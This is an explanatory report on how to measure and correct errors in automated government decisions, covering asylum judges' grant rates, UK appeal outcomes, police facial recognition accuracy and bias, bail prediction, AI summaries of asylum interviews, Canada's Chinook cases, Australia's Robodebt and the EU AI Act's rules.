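Immigration judges in the same city can grant asylum at very different rates. *Refugee Roulette* (Schoenholtz, Ramji-Nogales and Schrag, 2007) found that one judge in Miami granted 3% of asylum cases and another 75%. Recent gaps are even wider. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) found that over the six years to August 2025, judges' grant rates ranged from 4.8% to 97.1% in San Francisco and from 2.6% to 92.4% in New York.

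TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned* points out that if the cases are equivalent, their merits can't explain such differences. The gap also sets a minimum for the number of mistakes. Suppose that each case has one right answer and that a share *p* of the cases deserves asylum. The generous San Francisco judge must be wrong in at least 97.1% − *p* of cases, and the strict one in at least *p* − 4.8%. These add up to 92.3%, so the two judges' error rates would average at least 46%, whatever the right grant rate is. The calculation can't show which of them made the mistakes.

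The real minimum is probably lower. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) warns that denial rates also depend on the types of case a judge hears, whether the claimants are in detention and current policy. Grant rates have also been falling for years, which lowers the average for a recently appointed judge who has decided cases only in the stricter period. If such differences explain half the San Francisco gap, the minimum falls to 23%. That gap is also between the two most extreme judges in the court, so most pairs of colleagues would differ by less.

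Nor does agreement prove accuracy. Two judges who each grant half their cases might be granting different halves, or making the same mistakes.

Judges' decisions also change over time. TRAC looked at 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout the fiscal years 2021 to 2026. Three quarters of them denied a larger share of cases in 2026 than in 2021, by an average of 33 percentage points. The cases may have become weaker, or policy may have changed what judges could grant. Some judges may also have worried about their jobs, since 279 of their colleagues had resigned or been fired in two years. The grant rates alone don't show how much each of these factors mattered.

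### What happens to refusals in Britain

In Britain, judges allowed 39.5% of the asylum appeals they decided in 2025, according to AIDA's *Overview of statistical practice*. The rate fell to 36% in the last quarter, the lowest since 2015 (Particle.news' *UK Asylum Appeals Hit Record 80,333 as Waits Stretch to 63 Weeks*).

Those rates leave out refusals that the Home Office withdrew before a judge could rule. ECRE's *AIDA Country Report on the United Kingdom* counts 26,067 appeals that ended in 2025, about 31% of them by withdrawal. In the vast majority of these, the Home Office had withdrawn its refusal. If it did so in all of them, and judges decided every other appeal, about 58% of the appeals ended with the refusal overturned or withdrawn. That is an upper estimate, and the Home Office can still refuse a claim again after reconsidering it.

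Officials don't necessarily get 40% or 58% of refusals wrong, because people with stronger claims, or better lawyers, are probably more likely to appeal. A measure that covers every claim avoids this problem. The Home Office's *How many people are granted asylum in the UK?* reports that, for claims made between 2007 and 2022, the grant rate was on average 20 percentage points higher at the latest decision than at the first, which means that roughly one claimant in five was refused at first and later accepted.

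The rate of successful appeals can overstate or understate officials' errors. A claimant may have found new evidence, or her country may have become more dangerous while she waited, so the first official may have been right at the time. But some wrongly refused people never appeal, and almost nobody challenges a mistaken grant.

The Home Office's internal checks are much more favourable than the tribunal figures. *A quick one from me on the stats*, a post in an immigration newsletter, cites an internal fail rate of 6%. Some gap is natural because the two sets of figures cover different decisions, but an internal reviewer may also share the assumptions of the official who refused the claim. The same concern applies to the Home Office's finding that its AI summary and search tools had not changed the quality of decisions, because that finding relied on internal review.

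### Faces in a crowd

Face recognition is easier to test, because the person on camera either is or is not the person in the stored photograph, but the results are still easy to misread.

Suppose 100,000 people walk past a police camera and 20 of them are on the watchlist. The system finds 18 of the 20. It also wrongly flags about 17 of the other 99,980 people, or one in 6,000. The *false positive rate*, the share of unlisted passers-by whom the system flags, is under 0.02%, but nearly half of the alerts (17 of 35) are wrong.

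The share of wrong alerts depends heavily on how many wanted people walk past. With 200 wanted people instead of 20, the same system would find 180 and still flag about 17 people by mistake, so under 9% of its alerts would be wrong. With only two, about 90% would be wrong.

The invented rates are close to measured ones. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested software that Essex Police uses. Volunteers walked past police cameras among the ordinary crowd in London and Cardiff, and the software found them 89% of the time. With a watchlist of 18,000 faces, the laboratory expects one false alert for every 5,700 people who aren't on it. That estimate is rough because the laboratory scaled it down from a test with a watchlist of 180,000 faces, which produced only seven false alerts, all involving the same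 three volunteers.

#### Results from British streets and stations

Police deployments have reported far fewer false alerts than that.

| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, London, September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 10 | 962 |
| Fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, October 2025 to March 2026 | 470,000 | 1 | 173 |
| British Transport Police, London stations, from February 2026 | Over 500,000 | 1 | 0 |
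| Immigration Enforcement, port of Holyhead, November 2025 | About 7,500 | 0 | 1 |

The first row is still the Metropolitan Police's latest annual count, because the force had published no 2026 edition by November, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. The UK Parliament's science office, POST, reports that 2,067 of the force's 2,077 alerts that year were correct, so about 0.5% were wrong. The force uses software from NEC rather than Corsight, and might set it more strictly than the laboratory set Corsight's.

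The railway trial also used NEC software. By June 2026 it had scanned 330,000 faces and produced one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Its false positive rate was close to the Metropolitan Police's rate of about one in 300,000, even though it produced no correct alerts. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) gives a later total of over 500,000 faces and puts the cost at £320,000. The figures can't show whether wanted people stayed away from the stations or walked past undetected.

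The Croydon cameras scanned a similar number of faces and contributed to 173 arrests, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. The Holyhead trial, described in Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition*, was too small to show much about accuracy. A system that wrongly flagged one person in 2,500 would have about a 5% chance of scanning 7,500 faces without a false alert.

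A true alert also does not always justify an arrest. The Metropolitan Police made fewer than one arrest for every two true alerts. Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) describes officers questioning a man after an alert about court restrictions, not a warrant, and then letting him go.

#### People the cameras miss

None of these deployments recorded how many wanted people walked past without an alert, because nobody knew they were there. To count misses, researchers have to send known people past the camera. University of Cambridge researchers did this with nearly 200 volunteers during an Essex Police deployment, and the system identified about half of the volunteers on the watchlist, according to Vibe 107.6's *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras*.

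The laboratory's figure was 89%. It photographed its volunteers on the day they walked past the camera, while a real watchlist may hold pictures that are years old. It also asked them not to look down at their phones. Those conditions probably explain part of the difference. If the invented system found only 10 of the 20 wanted people, 17 of its 27 alerts would be wrong.

None of these figures compares the cameras with officers doing the same job. Reuters puts the Metropolitan Police watchlist at about 17,000 people, far more than an officer could memorise, so the software is almost certainly better at spotting people on it. For street stops, the force could more usefully compare how often officers stop the wrong person after a camera match with how often they do so when relying on descriptions or their own memory.

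#### Moving the threshold

The police can trade one kind of error for the other by changing the similarity score that triggers an alert. Applying the laboratory's results for Corsight to the invented crowd, with a watchlist of 18,000, gives these numbers:

| Threshold | Wanted people found, out of 20 | False alerts | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 18.8 | 120 | 87% |
| 50 | 18.3 | 53 | 74% |
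| 55 | 17.9 | 18 | 50% |
| 60 | 17.3 | 5 | 22% |

Lowering the facial recognition match threshold from 60 to 45 finds one or two more wanted people but sends officers to about 115 more innocent ones. Essex Police set the threshold at 55. The Police Chief Scientific Adviser had advised the force against going higher because the system might then miss dangerous offenders, according to Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026).

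#### Errors by ethnicity

The choice of threshold also affects how unequally the errors fall. The laboratory found no statistically significant difference in false alerts between ethnic groups at threshold 55, but only three people were affected, so a significant difference would have been hard to detect. At thresholds of 50 and below, the difference was significant. National police guidance suggests fewer than one false alert per 1,000 passers-by. At threshold 50, the system meets that standard for the volunteers as a whole, at one in 1,900, but the expected rate for Black women is about one in 375.

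The Cambridge study found a different imbalance. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that, among volunteers who were on the watchlist, the cameras were significantly more likely to identify Black people. A wanted white man therefore has a better chance of walking past unnoticed, which is unfair, but it's a different problem from stopping innocent Black people.

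Of the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts, eight involved Black people. The force says its demographic imbalances are not statistically significant and stresses that the sample is small, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The likelihood of this happening by chance depends on the ethnic mix of the people scanned. If half were Black and the system was equally likely to misidentify anyone, eight or more of the ten false alerts would involve Black people about one time in 18. If a third were Black, it would happen about one time in 300. The force could largely settle the question by publishing an estimate of the ethnic mix of the crowds it scanned.

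Searches after a crime show a larger difference between software and people. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software that searches the Police National Database, which holds millions of custody photographs. When the person being sought was in the test database, the software ranked the right photograph first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The volunteers in Howard and colleagues' experiment judged about three quarters of their face pairs correctly. This comparison favours the software, because the volunteers' pairs were deliberately hard and the photographs in the software test were mostly good.

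The laboratory also ran searches for people who weren't in the database, so any match was wrong. At a threshold of 0.8, the software returned a false match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate for Black women was 9.9%. At a threshold of 0.9, the software returned no false matches and still found 92% of the people who were in the database.

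UK police forces successfully lobbied to use a version of facial recognition software known to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. So even when software makes very few errors in laboratory tests, police can choose a setting that makes many more.

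### What a detained person would have done

Software that predicts conduct is harder to compare with officials. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) examines this problem for bail. A judge who releases a defendant finds out whether that person commits another crime or misses court, but nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done, as with refused visitors.

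Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants and detains 300. An algorithm would also release 700, but it would detain 100 of the people the judge released and release 100 of the people the judge detained. Court records show that 40 people in the first group went on to offend. There are no such records for the second group because the judge detained them. The algorithm's choices are safer than the judge's only if fewer than 40 people in the second group would have offended.

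The algorithm might predict that only 15 of the detained defendants would offend if released. But it bases this on released defendants with similar files, and the judge may have detained these defendants for reasons that aren't in their files, such as a threat to a witness in the courtroom.

Differences between judges offer a partial way round this. Suppose a court randomly assigns 1,000 defendants to each of two judges. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 180 offend, and the strict judge releases 700, of whom 119 offend. Researchers can have the algorithm pick the 200 riskiest of the lenient judge's 900 and count them as detained. The judge actually released all 200, so researchers know which of them offended. If 90 did, that leaves 90 offenders among the other 700, compared with 119 among the 700 the strict judge released, so the algorithm would have chosen whom to detain better than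 the strict judge did.

This method works only for people whom at least one judge was willing to release, so it cannot be used for the 100 defendants whom even the lenient judge detained. The result also depends on whether the records count offences or only arrests. Even an algorithm that predicts well may do little good as advice, since risk scores did not noticeably improve the Dane County judge's accuracy.

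An immigration authority could try the same comparison on visitor visas. If it assigned applications to officers at random, it could test how well software would have identified the people who overstayed among the visitors whom lenient officers admitted. ICE could in principle do the same for detention, using people whom some officers released but others would have held. ICE's 80% success rate can't replace this comparison because it counts any arrest as a success.

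### Whether to believe an asylum claimant

The comparison of lenient and strict judges doesn't work for asylum, because the state rarely learns whether a claimant would have been safe after returning. A developer without that information might train or test a language model on past decisions, but the US figures show that these vary by judge and over time. In San Francisco, a model that agreed with one judge on nearly every case would have to disagree with another on most of them. Averaging the judges' decisions doesn't solve the problem, because the national grant rate fell from above 50% earlier in Joe Biden's presidency to 5.5% in June 2026. A model that matched the earlier decisions perfectly would now seem wrong in nearly half of all cases, even if the claims had not changed.

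With a single model, a claimant's chances would no longer depend on which judge she drew, which would be an improvement on the situation in San Francisco. But the government would have replaced many judges' differing views with a single standard. If that standard were close to the strictest judge's, the results would look consistent, but refugees who might have drawn a generous judge would lose that chance.

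Language models need to be tested for consistency, because their answers may depend on how a claim is written as well as on what it says. A statement drafted by a lawyer and an interpreter's halting version can contain the same facts. An agency could give a model both versions, in random order and with no memory of the other, and see whether the answer changed. If it did, at least one of the two answers must be wrong, even if nobody knew which. This test is much harder to run on a judge, who would probably recognise the second version.

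Other language-model tasks in the same asylum case can be checked for errors. A specialist can compare a summary with the interview transcript, as Home Office specialists already do for a small sample. Officials could also summarise the same interviews, and specialists could mark both sets without knowing which summaries the model wrote. That would show whether the model makes fewer errors than officials in summarising interviews, though not in deciding whether the claimant was telling the truth.

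An agency can most easily support a claim of fewer errors when software identifies people, provided it tests the software at the match threshold and on the kind of photographs that police use. When software predicts conduct, the agency can support the claim only for the kinds of people whom some officials have released or admitted. When software assesses credibility, the agency can show that the software is more consistent than officials, but it has almost no way to show that the software is right more often.

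## Can a person find out about a wrong decision and undo it?

An error rate doesn't show how many wrong decisions are corrected before they cause harm. Suppose one system gets 40 of 1,000 cases wrong, and the people affected get 36 of those decisions reversed in time. Another gets 10 of 1,000 wrong, but only two are reversed in time. The second system makes fewer errors but harms eight people, twice as many as the first. A government can therefore tolerate more errors in fines that drivers can get cancelled within days than in decisions that end in detention or removal.

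To undo a wrong decision, a person generally needs four things:

- **Notice** that software played a part, and at which step.
- **Reasons specific to the case**, so that the person knows what to dispute.
- **Access to the record**, including whatever the software gave the official.
- **A remedy in time**, from someone who can reverse the decision before the harm is done.

People drop out at each stage. If 80% of those who reach each stage get past it, about 41% get past all four.

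| Decision | Notice | Specific reasons | Record | Remedy in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera fine, Queensland | The scheme is public | Yes | Yes, the photograph | Yes, a driver can go to court before paying |
| Visa refusal, Canada | Rarely | Yes, often brief | The file, but not everything the software produced | Often too late for the trip |
| Arrest after a face match, US | Rarely | Sometimes only that someone "has been identified" | Often only through a lawsuit | No |
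| Asylum refusal, UK | No | Yes, in a letter | The interview transcript, but not the AI summary | Usually, by appeal before removal |

The fine meets the conditions best and does the least damage if it is wrong. An arrest fails the last condition even if the police meet all the others. A court can compensate Christopher Gatlin for his 16 months in jail but can't give him back the time, so authorities have to catch such errors before they act.

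A person can sometimes win an appeal without being told that AI was used in the original decision. An immigration judge who hears an asylum appeal afresh may reach the right result without knowing that an AI summary misled the first official. But then nobody learns that the summary was at fault, and the same fault may affect hundreds of other claims.

### Summaries that claimants never see

The Home Office doesn't tell UK asylum claimants about its AI tools. Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, by the barristers Robin Allen KC, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, argues that common-law fairness already requires the Home Office to tell claimants that it is using AI and how, and to give them the output. The argument is strongest for interview summaries, because claimants are well placed to correct them.

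A claimant can also use data protection law. A summary of her interview is her personal data, so the Home Office must keep it accurate, let her see it, and correct any errors. An accurate transcript elsewhere in the file doesn't make up for an inaccurate summary. The law's immigration exemption applies only where using these rights would be likely to prejudice immigration control or the detection of abuses. The barristers can't foresee how correcting a summary would do that.

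They say that letting AI decide asylum claims would breach the duty to assess rigorously whether someone faces torture on return. They don't claim that using AI in asylum cases is always unlawful, and they see no failure to weigh the evidence if an official uses an AI summary as an aid and still properly considers all the source material. They also say the Home Office must investigate the tools' accuracy, bias and effect on decisions, and whether something other than AI could save as much time.

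A campaign group commissioned this opinion, which is based on public information from before the full rollout of the summaries. A court would also hear the government's side. Part of the opinion is now weaker, because the barristers found no clear guidance requiring officials to consider all the source material, and the minister has since told Parliament that they must. That answer does little to help a claimant see and correct the summary.

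A Home Office spokesperson replied that "AI will not decide asylum claims", according to Newswav's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases could be unlawful*. The department had earlier justified its silence by calling the summary tool an additional aid that doesn't replace the transcript. When an MP asked in April 2026 what happens if the AI makes errors, Norris answered that existing quality controls apply, but mentioned no way for a claimant to report an error.

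The government's position makes some sense if a summary is like an official's private notes, which nobody would expect to send to the claimant. But an official writes notes after reading or hearing the evidence, and can later explain them. A summary may reach the official before the transcript, and its mistakes are not the official's own.

The Home Office could send the claimant the summary along with the transcript, which she can already correct, and allow a few days for a reply. Someone would have to translate the summary for claimants who don't read English, many would need a lawyer to notice that an omission mattered, and the wait would be longer. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports the group's finding that officials have made about 42% fewer first decisions a month since April 2026 than in the same period of 2025.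 The fall may have nothing to do with the tools, but it makes their benefit to claimants harder to see.

For now, the appeal is the claimant's main protection. Electronic Immigration Network reports that Amnesty UK has warned that the Immigration and Asylum Bill would remove independent judicial scrutiny of Home Office decisions. If it did, claimants would rely more on the other three conditions, though these would also help them less.

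### What counts as an explanation

A dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract led the EU's highest court to decide how much a company must explain about an automated credit assessment. An Austrian mobile operator refused the contract to a customer, identified as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand.

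In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that requirement. An expert appointed by a court in Vienna had instead thought she needed the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor and a list of other scores for comparison.

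The explanation must let the person understand which of her data the system used, and how. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, adds that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much she may see. National law can't make trade secrets a general reason to refuse an explanation.

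An explanation of this kind would help Nodira. If the visa office told her that her file would have gone to the ordinary queue without the unexplained deposit, she would know to point to the contract on page 31. Such an explanation would be harder to produce for the half-page summary, because a language model doesn't add up a few factors that someone can vary one at a time. A copy of the summary would probably help her more than an account of how the model works.

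The right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so an authority may argue that it doesn't apply once an officer has approved the decision (the next section covers that dispute and the court's earlier *SCHUFA* ruling). Getting an explanation can also take longer than a person facing removal can wait. In CK's case, an Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law, but the EU judgment came in February 2025, and the case then went back to Vienna.

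### Canada's courts and the visa software

In Canada, applicants have repeatedly asked the Federal Court to overturn refusals in which officers used Chinook, an Excel-based tool that shows an applicant's details in a simpler form. Chinook is separate from the models that sort visitor visa applications. According to the International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, the immigration department says Chinook doesn't use AI to make or recommend decisions.

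Majid Haghshenas, a 33-year-old Iranian, applied for a Canadian work permit in a category for entrepreneurs. In March 2022, an officer at the embassy in Ankara refused him because the officer was not satisfied that he would leave Canada at the end of his stay. In *Haghshenas v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), he argued before the Federal Court of Canada that AI in the Chinook software had produced the refusal. The judge found that an officer had made the decision, and held that the issue was whether it was reasonable, regardless of the software used.

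The ruling reveals little about what Chinook contributed. According to CILA's *Federal Court of Canada jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools*, nobody had briefed the court on how the software works, and the government did not rebut the applicant's claims about it in its pleadings. Later judges have still relied on the ruling. Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI* describes a case in which the court dismissed a family's concerns about Chinook as speculation without "clear evidence". The court cited *Haghshenas* and three other 2023 rulings for the view that using Chinook is not presumptively a problem.

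That is difficult for applicants because the department holds the evidence they need. In *Mehrara* (2024), applicants who had been refused a study permit and a visa complained that they had too little information about Chinook's role. The Federal Court of Canada found nothing unfair in that, but overturned the refusals because they were unreasonable. Applicants are entitled to know "not much at all" about the software, according to Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

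*Mehrara* shows that people can win without proving anything about the software. This works when the mistake is visible in the file. A judge who found the car contract on page 31 could see that it explained Nodira's deposit, even without seeing the summary that omitted it. But people can't challenge a ranking this way. If software sent her file to a queue for closer scrutiny, the officer's reasons might look sensible and wouldn't show that someone with the same documents got a visa through the other queue.

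The courts have not changed their approach since. In *Kamyab* (January 2026), the Federal Court dismissed another challenge to an entrepreneur's work permit refusal, rejecting claims of "mass refusal" and inadequate reasons. In *The Federal Court’s dismissal of repetitive challenges to C-11 work permit refusals*, Yazdani (2026) reads the decision as confirming that applicants for temporary visas and work permits are owed only a low level of procedural fairness. A mid-2026 overview by Law360 Canada finds that courts still uphold software-assisted processing where an officer remains responsible for the decision.

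Applicants who win in court usually get a new decision, not a visa. Andrew Koltun, an Ontario immigration lawyer, told CJME that an officer refused his client, an Afghan refugee, without looking at all the evidence. The court sent the case back to the department for a new decision. Koltun argues that the department is simply moving its backlog to the Federal Court. A successful challenge will probably come too late for someone who wanted to attend a wedding.

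### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how an automated system can repeat the same mistake hundreds of thousands of times and leave each person to disprove it. The scheme used simple rules rather than AI, and it dealt with welfare payments, not policing or immigration.

Australians on benefits reported their earnings every two weeks, and those earnings determined their payment for that fortnight. From 2015, the government compared their reports with annual income figures from the tax office. When the two didn't match, it asked the person to explain. If they didn't reply, or couldn't produce the payslips, the system divided their annual income by 26 and used the result as their earnings for each fortnight.

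To see why this was wrong, suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar someone earns above A$100. Mia works for half the year, earning A$2,000 a fortnight, and claims nothing. She then loses her job and correctly receives the full A$500 for 13 fortnights.

| | What happened while Mia was on benefits | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
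| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$6,500 | A$650 |
| Alleged debt | A$0 | A$5,850 |

Every figure from the tax office is correct, and Mia reported her income honestly. The debt comes entirely from the assumption that she earned the same amount all year.

Before Robodebt, staff normally investigated a mismatch, for example by asking the employer for pay records. The scheme shifted that work to the people accused of owing money, some of whom needed years-old payslips from firms that had since closed. A mismatch justified an inquiry, but the government treated it as proof of a debt unless the person could show otherwise. An immigration agent who trusts a face match over a birth certificate similarly reverses the burden of proof.

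When the Federal Court of Australia approved a class-action settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from roughly 381,000 of them.

Some people got their own debts cancelled, but the scheme carried on. From 2017, a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The government didn't appeal, and the tribunal didn't publish the rulings, so other people couldn't use them. When a nurse named Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019, the government dropped her debt before a judge could rule on the method. In November 2019, after the scheme had run for more than four years, the government conceded a case brought by Deanna Amato, whose tax refund it had seized. It announced refunds in May 2020, and in September 2025 it agreed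 to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in July 2023 and called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. It also found that officials had received legal advice in 2014 that the plan would probably need a change in the law, yet the proposal to Cabinet stated that none was needed.

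The commission recommended that government departments tell people in plain language when they automate decisions, and give them a clear way to seek a review. It also wanted departments to let independent experts examine their rules and algorithms. An expert could have found the fault in Robodebt by working through a single case like Mia's, before any of the 433,000 people sued.

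## What the law allows a system to decide

Robodebt ran on fixed rules, so a law that covered only AI would not have stopped it. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, covers only systems that infer how to produce their output. That leaves out some automated decision-making, as the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) acknowledge. EU data protection law could have applied to a scheme like Robodebt because it restricts decisions made without human involvement, whatever software is used. Canada's federal directive on automated decisions could have applied too, because its definition includes rules-based systems.

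These laws limit software by different methods, so the same system can pass easily under one and fail under another. The AI Act lists uses and either bans them or attaches duties to them. The limits in data protection law depend on whether a person takes a real part in the decision. Canada grades systems by how much harm a decision can do, while American rules mostly cover one level of government or one tool at a time.

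### What EU police may not do

Most of the AI Act's bans have applied since February 2025. *Prohibited practices*, an overview by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, identifies three that concern law enforcement: individual risk assessments, biometric categorisation and remote biometric identification.

#### Predicting who will commit a crime

Police may not use AI to predict that someone will commit a crime if the prediction is based solely on personality traits or on *profiling*, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. Mondaq's *Prohibited AI Practices* explains that the ban does not cover software that supports a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linking the person to a crime.

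That exception is wide. In the European Commission's *Law Enforcement*, a set of draft examples, a tool that scores detained young suspects for their risk of reoffending is lawful in principle because police have already detained them on suspicion of a crime. Durham's reoffending tool would probably have qualified too. The exception could also apply after a wrongful arrest. If police in Germany had detained Christopher Gatlin because of a bad face match, they might then have been allowed to give him a risk score because he was in custody.

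In another of the Commission's examples, a child goes missing and software analyses registered sex offenders nearby, including their movements and past victims, to pick out potential suspects. None of them need have any known connection with the child. The Commission still puts the tool outside the ban because past crimes and other verifiable facts support the assessment. The ban also doesn't cover predictions about places, such as which streets will see burglaries next week, provided they don't point to identifiable people.

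#### Scanning faces in public

The Act bans police from using live remote biometric identification in public places, which covers most cameras that compare passers-by with a watchlist, but it allows three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may use it against a specific and imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of terrorism. They may also use it to find someone suspected of certain listed crimes, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years, according to an unofficial copy of *Article 5*. A national law must permit the use, and police normally need prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. Even then, a match alone can't justify a decision with adverse legal effects.

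A standing watchlist of 17,000 people, like the one London's Metropolitan Police uses, would be hard to fit into those exceptions. The software mistook Callum for a man who had failed to appear in court. That man would qualify only if the original charge was serious enough.

The law treats the same camera differently at a border. The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* lists live face recognition at border crossings as a high-risk use, which means that authorities may use it if they meet extra duties. The nearly 200 organisations that campaigned over the draft Act had wanted it banned there. They had also wanted a ban on AI lie detectors, but the Commission's examples of high-risk uses include software that analyses a visa applicant's voice and gives the consular officer indicators of truthfulness.

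The ban on biometric categorisation covers systems that infer someone's race, politics, religion or sexual orientation from their body or face. It allows sorting biometric data in law enforcement, according to *Article 5*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text. The Act separately bans building a face database by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras. Clearview AI, which matched Angela Lipps, built its database this way from pictures on the internet.

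### What counts as high-risk

Some police uses of AI that the Act doesn't ban still carry duties on testing, record-keeping and human oversight. Statewatch's *Annex I* lists five such uses in policing: assessing who may become a victim of crime, detecting lies, evaluating the reliability of evidence, assessing who may offend, and profiling people during an investigation. The migration list has four: detecting lies, assessing the risk a person poses, helping to examine applications, and detecting or identifying people.

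The Act exempts a system on these lists from the high-risk duties if it performs only a narrow procedural task, prepares material for a person's assessment, improves work that a person has finished, or looks for patterns in past decisions. A system that profiles people never qualifies for this exemption.

The Commission's two sets of examples suggest how tools like those used in Britain, Spain, Australia and the United States would fare under the Act:

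| Kind of tool | Status in the draft examples | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for victims of partner violence | High-risk | Profiles a person to estimate danger |
| Ranking visa applicants by predicted overstay | High-risk | Steers named people towards stricter checks |
| Signals about whether an asylum story is plausible | High-risk | Assesses evidence the examiner relies on |
| Neutral interview summary | Exempt | Prepares the file |
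| Completeness check on a visa form | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
| Camera that spots drivers using phones | Not listed | Checks a road rule |
| Police website chatbot giving general information | Not listed | Administrative help |

Number-plate readers can be high-risk or not, depending on what they flag. The Commission treats software as vehicle logistics, which is not high-risk, if it flags a car for technical inspection because its journey took unusually long. The software becomes high-risk if it flags the named traveller as a migration risk. The American Border Patrol's system starts with vehicles, but police end up questioning the drivers. A European agency could try to describe such a system as being only about cars. Border guards may check the passengers of a flagged vehicle without changing the system's classification, as long as the check is a standard consequence of the flag.

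#### A summary that leaves out page 31

The exemption for summaries is the weakest point in this scheme. The draft treats a neutral summary as only preparation, even though a summary can settle a case. A summariser loses the exemption if it adds things the applicant never said, judges credibility or connects the applicant's statements to the legal framework. The Commission doesn't explain what happens if the summariser leaves something out.

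It is stricter about software that files documents, which must not rank items by importance or omit any. So a filing tool that dropped the contract on page 31 of Nodira's application would lose its exemption, while a summarizing tool that left the contract out might keep it. Her lawyer could argue that such a summary isn't neutral, and could add that it called the deposit "unexplained" when page 31 explained it. But her lawyer would hardly need this argument, because the same system suggested a refusal, and the exemption excludes tools that suggest outcomes.

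Providers classify their own systems, and market regulators supervise them. The classification depends on the provider's intended purpose, as shown in its instructions, contracts and advertising. A company that sells a general assistant as suitable for everything can't avoid the duties with a one-line exclusion in its terms of service. A visa office that uses such an assistant to assess applicants may take over the provider's duties, because it has changed the system's purpose. These guidelines are a draft and would not be binding even in final form. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

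#### Two people for every match

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires each high-risk system to be designed so that its overseers can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is a modest demand, since warnings made no apparent difference in the Joint Research Centre's hiring and lending experiment.

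Remote biometric identification has a stronger rule. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the right competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The volunteers in Howard and colleagues' experiment give a rough idea of the effect. When the label was "same person", they accepted 25% of false matches and 72% of true ones. Suppose 100 alerts include 10 false ones:

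| | False alerts confirmed | True alerts confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 2.5 of 10 | 65 of 90 |
| Two independent reviewers | 0.6 of 10 | 47 of 90 |

The second reviewer removes about three quarters of the remaining false alerts, but also rejects 18 more true ones. Officers checking easier photographs would reject fewer true alerts. The gain depends on the reviewers making errors independently, but two people comparing the same two similar faces may well make the same mistake. According to the Act's explanatory text, quoted by Mishcon de Reya, one of the two can be the person operating the system, and automatic logs of both confirmations could be enough. The text does not require the first reviewer's answer to be hidden from the second.

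EU or national lawmakers can also remove the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. Mistakes in these areas can lead to an arrest. A country could reasonably use the exception for an officer who is following someone down a street and can't wait for a colleague, but it is harder to justify for a detective who has days to prepare a warrant application.

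When police search recorded footage, the Act also bars them from making a decision with adverse legal effects solely because of a match. St. Louis police could have claimed to satisfy that rule in Gatlin's case because they also had the guard's identification, even though it came from a line-up built around the match.

#### The delay to December 2027

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the policing and migration lists. The EU blamed late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The same regulation weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations must now support their employees' understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level of it.

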